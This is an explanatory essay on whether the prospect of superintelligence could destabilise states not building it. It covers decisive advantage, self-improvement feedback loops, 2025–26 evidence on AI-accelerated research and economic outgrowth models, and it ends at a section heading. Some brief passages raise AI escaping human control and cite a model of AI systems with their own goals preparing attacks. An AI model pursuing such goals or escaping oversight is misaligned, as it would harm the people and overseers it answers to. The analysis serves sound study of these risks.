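# Why the approach of superintelligence could destabilise states that are not building it

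## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, engineering and strategy. No such system exists yet, but some strategists argue that governments already have reason to fear the prospect of one, even if it does exactly what its owner asks. If one state got superintelligence first, they argue, all other states would lose their security and bargaining power, because the owner could outproduce, ignore or disarm them. Governments that see this coming have reason to act beforehand through sabotage, war or a hurried alliance, which could upset relations between states well before anyone finishes the system.

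The leader is the state that observers expect to have superintelligence first, and the companies building it there. At the end of 2026 that means the United States or China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar and names three private American firms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of innovation. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used for AI, and China had about 15 percent.

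### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A lead in AI can widen quickly.
2. A wide lead gives its holder power over other states, economic or military.
3. The leader cannot make a believable promise not to use that power.
4. Other states can see this coming.
5. Acting before the leader gets there is cheaper, or likelier to succeed, than acting afterwards.

The conclusion is that the prospect of superintelligence unsettles relations between states before the system exists.

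The lead widens because AI does the AI research. If AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, the state with the best system also improves its system fastest, and a gap of a few months can grow into one that no rival can close. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) makes the strongest form of this claim. It argues that once AI has automated the key bottlenecks of research, every strategically important capability depends on how good a state's strongest AI is at AI research. Sceptics reply that rivals can stay close behind by copying, stealing or rediscovering each advance. This disagreement matters because the argument depends on how large the gap is, not on who reaches superintelligence first. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States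 supreme. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its standing.

*The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes two routes to power over other states. Large numbers of automated scientists could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. Robot factories could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year, until the leader's economy dwarfed the rest. The two routes need separate treatment because the argument that nuclear weapons would deter even a superintelligent attacker doesn't address the economic route, which requires no attack. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines the United States producing 99 percent of world output. The figure is an illustration, not a forecast, of how far some people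 think the economic route alone could go.

The argument so far assumes only that the leader cannot bind its future actions, not that it is malicious. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, since the normal means of international pressure would no longer work on it. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able to break it without consequences. If somebody found a way to make the leader's promise binding, much of the argument would no longer hold, because rivals have less to fear from a powerful state that is bound by its promises.

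Foresight concerns what governments believe. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American laboratories can keep it out. But he notes that spies can report what a rival is building far more easily than anyone can predict what an unprecedented technology will do. He estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is one researcher's judgement about one pair of countries, and it combines several of the five premises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, accepts that superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it but thinks it "very far from obvious" that rivals would take the threat seriously enough, early enough, to risk a war. They might not notice what was happening, might miss its implications, or might half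 believe the threat and still be unwilling to escalate that far.

The last premise is that a state falling behind has fewer options the longer it waits, and it is usually illustrated with nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* asks the reader to imagine being Russia and hearing that America will have nuclear weapons next year. Russia can surrender or try some desperate gambit to destroy the programme, but a year later the gambit will no longer be possible. Political scientists call such a move preventive action, meaning action taken when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It need not be violent. Forethought applies the same logic to diplomacy, warning that America's allies will have less leverage the longer they wait to ask for guarantees.

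### Why this is not the argument about extinction

The better-known worry about superintelligence is that it will escape human control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humans to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The fate of humans would likewise depend on the machine. If that happened, the state that built the system would suffer the same fate as everyone else, and the remedy is to learn how to control such systems.

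The argument about states assumes that a superintelligence would obey the state that built it. Solving the control problem would therefore not protect other states, and it might make their position worse, since a reliable system is easier to use against them than an unreliable one. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an op-ed for *Time*, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt write that if China came to the brink of superintelligence first, American security would be under existential threat whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, separate three dangers of a race: being overtaken by a rival, war, and humanity losing control of AI. They regard only the loss of control as new. Rivals have overtaken each other and fought over it in earlier arms races.

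A reader who thinks loss of control is far-fetched cannot dismiss the argument about states on that ground. A government that takes both risks seriously has two reasons to act, and for a weak state the risks add up. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a country that must hope for the best from a superpower needs it to win the race without setting off a devastating war, keep control of its system, and then respect the country's sovereignty. Even if the superpower meets the first two conditions, it will have the power to violate that sovereignty.

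### Two meanings of "destabilise"

People who say that superintelligence would destabilise other states mean one of two things by it, and often slide from one to the other.

Writers who make this argument may mean that a state loses its position, though they differ on how much it loses. Delaney's test for China is met only if the Communist Party has fallen from power or the country is no longer a great power. Forethought describes a milder outcome for America's allies, whose citizens could become very rich in absolute terms and live free of interference while their governments counted for little economically. Some people would not call that a disaster, but it would still be a large shift in power between states.

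People who make this argument may also use "destabilise" to mean that war becomes more likely. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that states falling behind will at some point realise they have one last chance to stop the leader, and that one of them may take it, starting a highly destructive war between major powers.

Rendall and colleagues observe that a decisive advantage could take international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above the states, to hierarchy. That hierarchy might be quite peaceful, even though every state except the leader would have lost its position. States could also go to war over a lead that would never have produced a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about nuclear forces, where even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

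The two meanings also need different evidence. For states to lose their position, the lead must actually widen and give the leader power over others, and the leader's promises must be unreliable. War becomes more likely if some government merely believes these things and thinks it would gain by striking early. Good evidence that a lead in AI does not last would therefore settle the worry about lost position, but the worry about war would remain until the frightened government had seen and trusted that evidence.

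### Who is on the outside

"States that are not building it" is a loose description, because a state with a large AI programme can still be threatened if it expects to come second by a wide margin. Hendrycks and Schmidt illustrate this by reversing the usual roles. They argue that if China were ahead and close to superintelligence, the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. The United States, the world's strongest AI power, would then be acting from the same fear that the argument ascribes to its rivals.

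A trailing rival is a major power that is behind the leader in AI but strong enough to threaten or attack it. China fits this description today, and it has more options than any other state that isn't leading, because it can try both to catch up and to hold the leader back.

Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but little frontier AI. Hendrycks and Schmidt give Vladimir Putin little chance of obtaining superintelligence first, and Delaney infers that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a leading state's AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. A state that can do great damage but cannot keep up in AI is arguably in the most dangerous position this argument describes.

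A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence that can neither win the race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. Segal's list of "middle AI powers" includes India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and the European Union, which is not a state but negotiates like one on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines the group slightly differently, as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer on their soil, and so cannot regulate models as they are made, but have a large enough market or enough influence to affect how companies deploy them.

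Many of these countries depend on the United States for protection, and it is also a likely leader in AI. They have less reason to fear an American attack than to fear that America will no longer need them. Forethought asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States denied it access to frontier AI, and treats this as a hard question. Some middle powers are in a stronger position than this suggests. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make products that are currently essential to the AI supply chain.

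Most poorer states have neither. Segal doubts that even the middle powers will ever catch up if frontier AI keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI begins to improve itself. He is more pessimistic about developing economies. He adds that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A country in this group could therefore lose its bargaining power to a company without any government deciding that it should.

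Where a private company is building superintelligence, the leading state's own government and public are not building it either. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, and he warns that laboratories with superintelligence could use it to seize power. Relations between government and laboratories are already bad in places. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) worry more about the public than about the government, and count damage to liberal democracy among the main risks of a race. The argument fits this case only in part, because a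 government can regulate or take over a company on its own territory, which no foreign state can do, and it can act early and without a war.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument takes its terms from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one chapter, Bostrom asks whether the frontrunner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to prevail over all its rivals combined if it chose to. The book is mainly about the machine, however, and less about rivalry between governments.

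In June 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence was a matter of national security. He wrote that those who had it would wield "complete dominance over those who don't", and concluded that the United States must win the race to build it. Later that year a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI. In December Katzke and Futerman argued that the same reasoning counts against racing. Racing is attractive if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, but those assumptions also imply that a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to fight.

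In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole possession of superintelligence. They proposed a system of deterrence based on that expectation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They focused mainly on the United States, China and Russia.

Papers written on behalf of other countries followed within the year. In November 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed a joint effort by countries outside the two superpowers. It leaves open whether these "bridge powers" will act before their dependence deepens. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, published about a week later, is much more pessimistic about what middle powers could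 achieve by siding with a superpower and hoping for the best. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends national "sovereign AI" strategies, which make most sense if the gap with the superpowers stays small enough for a middle power to live with.

Many people reject the whole argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts those who expect a winner-take-all contest, ending in "utter strategic subordination" for the losers, with those who see a standard technological race in which countries should stay competitive for ordinary reasons. It also cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the United States and China are not really racing at present and that American companies have used talk of a race to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues, who take the dangers of superintelligence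 very seriously, at least partly agree with him. In 2026 they judged that China did not yet appear determined to build it first.

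## Whether a lead in AI grows into a decisive advantage

Whether the first premise holds depends on whether progress in AI keeps accelerating, and on how well followers can keep up.

### How large an advantage counts as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the position of an AI project whose technology and other assets are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He treats separately the question of whether the project would then suppress its competitors and form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

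Most first movers gain much less than a decisive advantage. A company that reaches a market first may earn high profits for some years while its competitors survive, and a country's rivals can likewise survive its lead in weapons. By Bostrom's count, the United States had the atomic bomb about 49 months before the Soviet Union, which became a superpower anyway. People still disagree about whether America could have used those four years to dominate the world. In the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, one reader thought an immediate attack on Soviet cities might have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

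Katzke and Futerman use a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", for superiority over the armed forces of every state without superintelligence. They argue that to provide this advantage, superintelligence would have to improve military capability extremely rapidly or suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons. Bostrom's definition also counts "other advantages", so a state might in principle meet it through economic power alone.

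Delaney adds a stronger term, "overwhelming strategic advantage", for a state that would prevail with negligible harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage would almost certainly get what it wants, but it might suffer serious harm in the process. It could lose cities to surviving nuclear weapons, give up trade with the country it attacked, or divert resources from its own rapid growth. Its leader might leave rivals alone to avoid that harm.

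Grace notes that AI systems could together far outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled the different copies. She considers this the usual outcome for a new technology. To gain a decisive advantage, a leading state would therefore need some control over the companies that built its systems. Bostrom thinks it would probably take that control, because governments would try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to superintelligence.

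### How AI research could feed on itself

The usual reason for expecting a small lead to grow is a feedback loop in AI research. AI systems take over part of the work of devising improvements, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and they help find algorithms that get more capability from the same computing power. The next system is therefore more capable and does more of the research, or does it better, so the next improvement arrives sooner. A follower benefits from the same feedback but has a weaker system. If the effect is strong enough, the leader gains more each month and the gap widens even though both are improving.

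An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its case for one on how quickly the supply of AI labour is growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, and improvements after the main training run may add another factor of three. Together these amount to a more than thirtyfold increase each year in the effective resources behind the best models. The paper argues that once AI contributes as much thinking to research as people do, total research effort will start to grow roughly as fast as AI's contribution.

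More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries are made first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when AI's contribution to its own improvement would be strong enough to overcome this. They hold the number of researchers and computing power fixed, and consider what happens when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. If the rate of further improvement then rises by less than 1 percent, growth slows towards zero. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth continues exponentially. If it rises by more, growth keeps getting faster, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

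Two effects together determine how much progress in AI speeds up further progress. The first is the effect of existing knowledge on later discovery, which in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has been too weak to sustain growth without ever more researchers. The second is the feedback loop between AI and the algorithms it helps improve. The loop's strength is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, multiplied by how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes more capable, so weakness in either factor weakens the loop. AI could be excellent at research and still not produce an intelligence explosion if better algorithms no longer made it much more capable.

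Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, but following such a curve for a while would be enough to open a very large gap between the leader and everyone else.

### A follower six months behind

To see why the shape of the curve matters so much, suppose two states run identical AI programmes, except that one started six months later.

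If a leader is six months ahead of a rival and capability doubles every four months for both, the leader is one and a half doublings ahead, or about 2.8 times as capable. Although this growth is extremely fast, the ratio would still be 2.8 after ten years.

Now suppose that growth accelerates, with capability proportional to one divided by the time left until some takeoff date. The follower always has six months more to go than the leader, so the leader's advantage is the time it has left plus six months, divided by the time it has left:

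| Time the leader has left | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.25 |
| 12 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 5 weeks | about 6 |
| 1 week | 27 |

For most of this period, the lead looks smaller than in the first case. It widens almost entirely in the last few weeks, so a government that watched only the ratio would get very little warning.

If the percentage growth rate falls, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. For example, if capability rises by the same amount every month, a leader that started six months before the follower is twice as capable one year after starting, but only about 1.1 times as capable after five years.

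The follower stays six months behind in all three cases. When two states are on the same path, the ratio between them widens only if growth accelerates, however fast it is. A leader on a steeper path than its rival, for example because it has more chips, can widen the ratio without acceleration. If both start level and the leader doubles every four months while the follower doubles every eight, the leader is eight times ahead after two years.

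Bostrom gives an example of how a lead can grow when progress accelerates. One project is six months ahead of another, and each needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. Each spends the first nine months reaching the point where AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and the last three covering the rest. Although the two transitions overlap, the leader has strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches that turning point. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, whose gap widens when the one in front passes the top and starts downhill.

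Bostrom acknowledges that real growth would eventually run into physical limits. In the example, the follower would reach the same limit six months after the leader, unless the leader prevented it. A lead of this kind is therefore temporary unless the leader uses it to stop others from catching up, perhaps by disabling competing projects.

How long the opportunity must last depends on what the leader has to do with it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest in which the leader prepares an attack while the follower, starting later, prepares a defence. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and the follower's preparations put together. If the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence takes 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance falls to about 0.3 percent. (The choice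 of days is arbitrary; any unit gives the same result.)

Their contestants are AI systems with their own goals, but the same comparison applies to states, where it probably favours the follower. A state that wants to disarm another must usually build and deploy physical equipment, which takes longer than writing software. Some followers also have a defence in the nuclear weapons they built decades ago. A six-month lead might therefore be too short to disarm a rival, even if the gap in capability were very large.

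### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They set the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using past data on computing power and index scores. On these estimates, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

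The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and Claude gained 16 points over roughly the same period. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, or roughly 60 percent of the required strength, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. They also say they have almost no direct evidence for this number, which affects the result more than any other. The benefit per point appears to be rising, so they don't rule out that the loop will cross the threshold soon.

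Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a different model. He divides the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. In the simplest version of his model, extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that self-improvement is sustaining itself, and self-improvement that has only just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress for some time.

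Burtsev's model also limits how sudden an intelligence explosion could be, because a gain in capability can't contribute to further gains until it is built into a finished successor. If each generation doubled an extra gain and took six months to build, the gain could double no faster than once every six months. Growth over days or weeks would also require a shorter time between generations.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests do not show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported some of this evidence in September. Anthropic says the share was below 1 percent in February, and it used its own models to make the ratings. But this share measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its research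 to AI without finishing much sooner.

In November, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a more direct estimate based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and concluded that growth in computing power did not explain it.

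The estimate has serious weaknesses, most of which METR itself pointed out. Its index relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

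Even so, the study is the best evidence yet that the loop has started to work. One would expect AI to roughly double the pace of progress early in an intelligence explosion, but also if it gave researchers a single large boost and progress then continued at a steady, faster rate. Telling these apart would require measuring the pace again after another generation or two of models. Whether Chinese companies have sped up by a similar amount matters just as much for the gap between states, and METR studied only one American company.

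The same study shows that a large speed-up for individual workers can become a much smaller one for their company. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees thought that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company as a whole had become about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, because if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. The parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

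Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human instructions or approval. These delays would matter less if AI became good enough to work unsupervised, but a company afraid of losing a race might stop supervising it before then.

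### Whether followers can keep up

Sceptics expect rivals to stay close behind the leader, which is known as fast-following. The simplest way to do this is to steal the model. A trained AI system is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the system without paying to develop it. Delaney thinks a large gap might never open if China could keep stealing weights well into an intelligence explosion.

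But a stolen copy starts to go out of date at once. In the accelerating example, suppose that the follower always has the leader's model from one month before. With five weeks left, the leader is about 1.9 times ahead instead of 6, and with one week left it is still more than five times ahead. Regular theft makes the lead much smaller and delays its growth, which may be enough to prevent a decisive advantage if growth in AI capability levels off soon enough. But theft only works while the leader's security is poor, and a leader that understood the stakes would have strong reason to improve it.

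A government that steals a model also needs computers to run it. Delaney warns that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. By Segal's figures for computing power, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same automated researcher as China. One reader of Grace's guide asked why a government that had obtained a rival's code couldn't run it immediately. Another suggested that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit different hardware.

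Followers can also keep up without stealing anything. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's guide, argues that new technologies usually spread around the world, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument, discussed in Miles Brundage's *Superintelligence review*, that a single project is unlikely to leave all the others behind because innovation is spread over many people and organisations. In nine years of working in AI, Hanson had never seen one design choice make a huge difference compared with getting many details right.

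Christiano's figure is a good argument against a start-up taking over the world, but a much weaker one against a state doing so. The United States already has most of the world's AI computing power and several of its best laboratories, so it would need a far smaller jump than a start-up would. Christiano also acknowledged that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition. Hanson's objection is stronger, because a rival can rediscover a thousand small improvements one at a time, and keeping any one of them secret would not stop it.

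Recent measurements of publicly available models show the followers close behind the leaders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, on which people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, against 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's, the strongest Chinese entries in the top group. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was 3.3 percent behind the best closed one, a wider gap than the 0.5 percent of August 2024.

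These figures probably understate how far the followers lag in AI research, the ability that drives the loop. Voters on a leaderboard mostly judge answers to everyday questions, and two models that are equally pleasant to talk to may differ a great deal in how well they do AI research. Public rankings also leave out the systems that companies use internally and haven't released. The gap in research ability could therefore grow without showing up on the leaderboard.

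A large lead can also make copying harder. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind, which slows the cyclist in front and shelters those behind. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses that shelter. Similarly, a state that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. If it has been working on a different approach, switching could take many months even if its spies can see everything.

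Companies have already begun to keep their methods secret to avoid helping rivals catch up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat that the company had removed details from METR's study partly because publishing the causes of its speed-up might provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". If improvements circulated freely, the whole field might accelerate together. Burtsev shows that progress can become self-amplifying across a group of laboratories even when no single laboratory could achieve this alone. For example, suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 70 percent as large at the same laboratory and 40 percent as large at the other. The total is 110 percent, so each round of gains is larger than the last. A leader that relied on such exchanges would have to share its speed-up with its rivals or give it up.

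A shortage of chips could stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI research for everyone. Experiments take up most of the computing power used in that research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing on experiments in 2024 and 10 percent on final training runs. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they bring any benefit. In the extreme case they describe, a new algorithm adds nothing beyond a certain point until someone has built the data centre to use it. Data centres are slow to build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has considered a future in which energy and chip shortages halt progress, but that the company thinks this unlikely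 because the curves show no sign of flattening.

A chip shortage would not clearly help the followers. It would make runaway acceleration less likely, and so keep the leader's relative advantage steadier. But the size of that advantage would then depend mostly on who had the chips, which favours America. A chip-limited race could leave China permanently behind by a margin it disliked but could tolerate. States with hardly any chips would be much further behind, whether or not runaway acceleration ever occurred.

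Even a very large lead in AI research might take years to become power over other states. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is likelier to speed up first in narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in messier work could remain slow. Businesses have been slow to benefit so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily by developing and adopting it themselves.

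This is a strong objection to a sudden takeover by economic or military means, but a leader could use some of its advantage before its economy or army changed. Delaney suggests that it might interfere with its rivals' AI development first and build up industrial and military superiority afterwards. A narrowly capable AI might excel at breaking into computer systems. If the leader delayed the follower's next model by another six months, it would have more time for the slower industrial and military build-up.

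## How a state loses bargaining power without being attacked

Other states could lose their influence without being attacked if the state leading in AI stopped needing what they offer. In a negotiation, each side's power depends on how well it would manage without a deal. Germany can refuse an American demand today partly because American companies would also suffer if trade between the two countries broke down. If America could cheaply replace everything it gets from Germany, Germany would have much less power to refuse.

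### What other states have to offer

Skilled people would probably lose their bargaining value first. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. A country that educates such people has something the leading AI state wants, but only until AI can do their work.

Components should keep their value longer, because even if an AI system worked out how to build the Dutch machines that print circuits onto chips, somebody would still have to put up the factory and find suppliers for thousands of parts. Foreign markets lose importance as the leader's own economy outgrows the others and foreigners buy a smaller share of what its companies sell. Military bases abroad would matter less if drones and missiles could operate from home, although a radar station that watches the Arctic would still have to be near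 it.

A country leading in AI would offer less for other countries' votes at the United Nations, or for their participation in sanctions, as it grew stronger. AI can't replace this support, but the leader would seek it mostly when it couldn't get its way alone. A country that supplies machinery or minerals would therefore probably keep its leverage for longer than one that supplies expertise or diplomatic support.

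### How one country could outgrow the rest

Suppose that a country with 25 percent of world output, roughly America's share today, grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After ten years its economy is almost 14 times its original size and the rest of the world's is 1.34 times, so the country produces about 77 percent of world output. If the others manage 20 percent a year, the result is very different:

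| Years | Leader's share if the rest grow 3% a year | Leader's share if the rest grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 52% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 43% |
| 20 | 97% | 62% |

The leader grows equally fast in both columns, so its dominance depends heavily on whether its growth spreads to other countries.

An economy growing 30 percent a year would double in size about every 2.6 years, whereas countries have recently taken about 30 years. Better software alone could not produce this growth, because most production needs buildings, machines, energy and manual work. AI would have to run robots that do the manual work and build more robots, and the country would have to find enough energy and raw materials for them. A gap with other countries would open only if they failed to adopt the same technology and did not stop the process by force.

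In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly. He disagrees because an economy with such AI can turn output into more labour by building more chips and robots, and that labour produces more output. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets larger.

In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Output at time *t* is *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*), where *Y₀* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. If two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and don't trade, the larger one's share rises to 67 percent when it has doubled, 86 percent when it has grown tenfold, and 98 percent when it has grown a hundredfold.

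Trade changes who wins. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if America went it alone with 25 percent of world output, the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could leave the rest behind. He thinks America might get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (A quarter of the world's output can't grow to eight quarters, but if American output rose from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, America's share would be 73 percent.)

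Even a country with more than half of world output would need foreign suppliers, and cutting them off would hurt its economy. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that reduces output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The country would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy could double within a year or less, it would soon recover. Its growth would give it bargaining power, because it could withstand a breakdown in trade better than its partners could. The threat of ending trade might be enough to win terms that kept it ahead.

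The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could try to outgrow authoritarian countries together. But an ally might be the next to fall behind. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a binding commitment might hold such a bloc together, but without one of these, allies that helped build it would have good reason to worry about their own place in it.

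An economic lead, like a lead in AI research, could disappear once growth reached its limits. Davidson argues that a leader could keep its lead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90 percent of world output for a few decades might take 90 percent of the solar system and keep it. This depends on technology far beyond anything that exists, and on other countries letting it happen.

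### Why much of the gain could go elsewhere

Davidson's own doubts are mainly about the spread of technology. A leader with superintelligence would have plenty of thinking to sell, but thinking is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. He gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to make better robots with the machines they already have. The new robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. American companies would compete to sign such deals because they would make a great deal of money from them.

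How the two countries would share the profit depends on competition among American suppliers. A single supplier could charge German manufacturers nearly everything its advice was worth to them. If several suppliers sold similar systems, they would undercut each other and the manufacturers would keep most of the gain. Forethought adds that inventors of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the benefit. In either case, the German government could tax and regulate the factories because they would be in Germany.

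Probably the best objection to the idea of a peaceful takeover is that other countries don't need to match the leader's AI if they can keep buying it. To stop them, an American government would have to forbid its companies to make some of the most profitable sales in history, and might lose the customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson expects a government to do this only in unusual circumstances, such as a contest with authoritarian states or a coup by a small group that wanted to dominate the world.

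However, a factory's location doesn't determine who profits from it. American companies could use their earnings to buy the German factories, or build systems that refuse to help foreign competitors copy their products. American companies already buy promising foreign ones. Chatham House counts Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain, though at the time almost everybody saw it as a compliment to British AI.

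Technology may also spread more slowly once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company made up of AI systems. That would protect the leader's research methods much more than robots the leader sold abroad, which buyers could take apart.

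### The power to withhold
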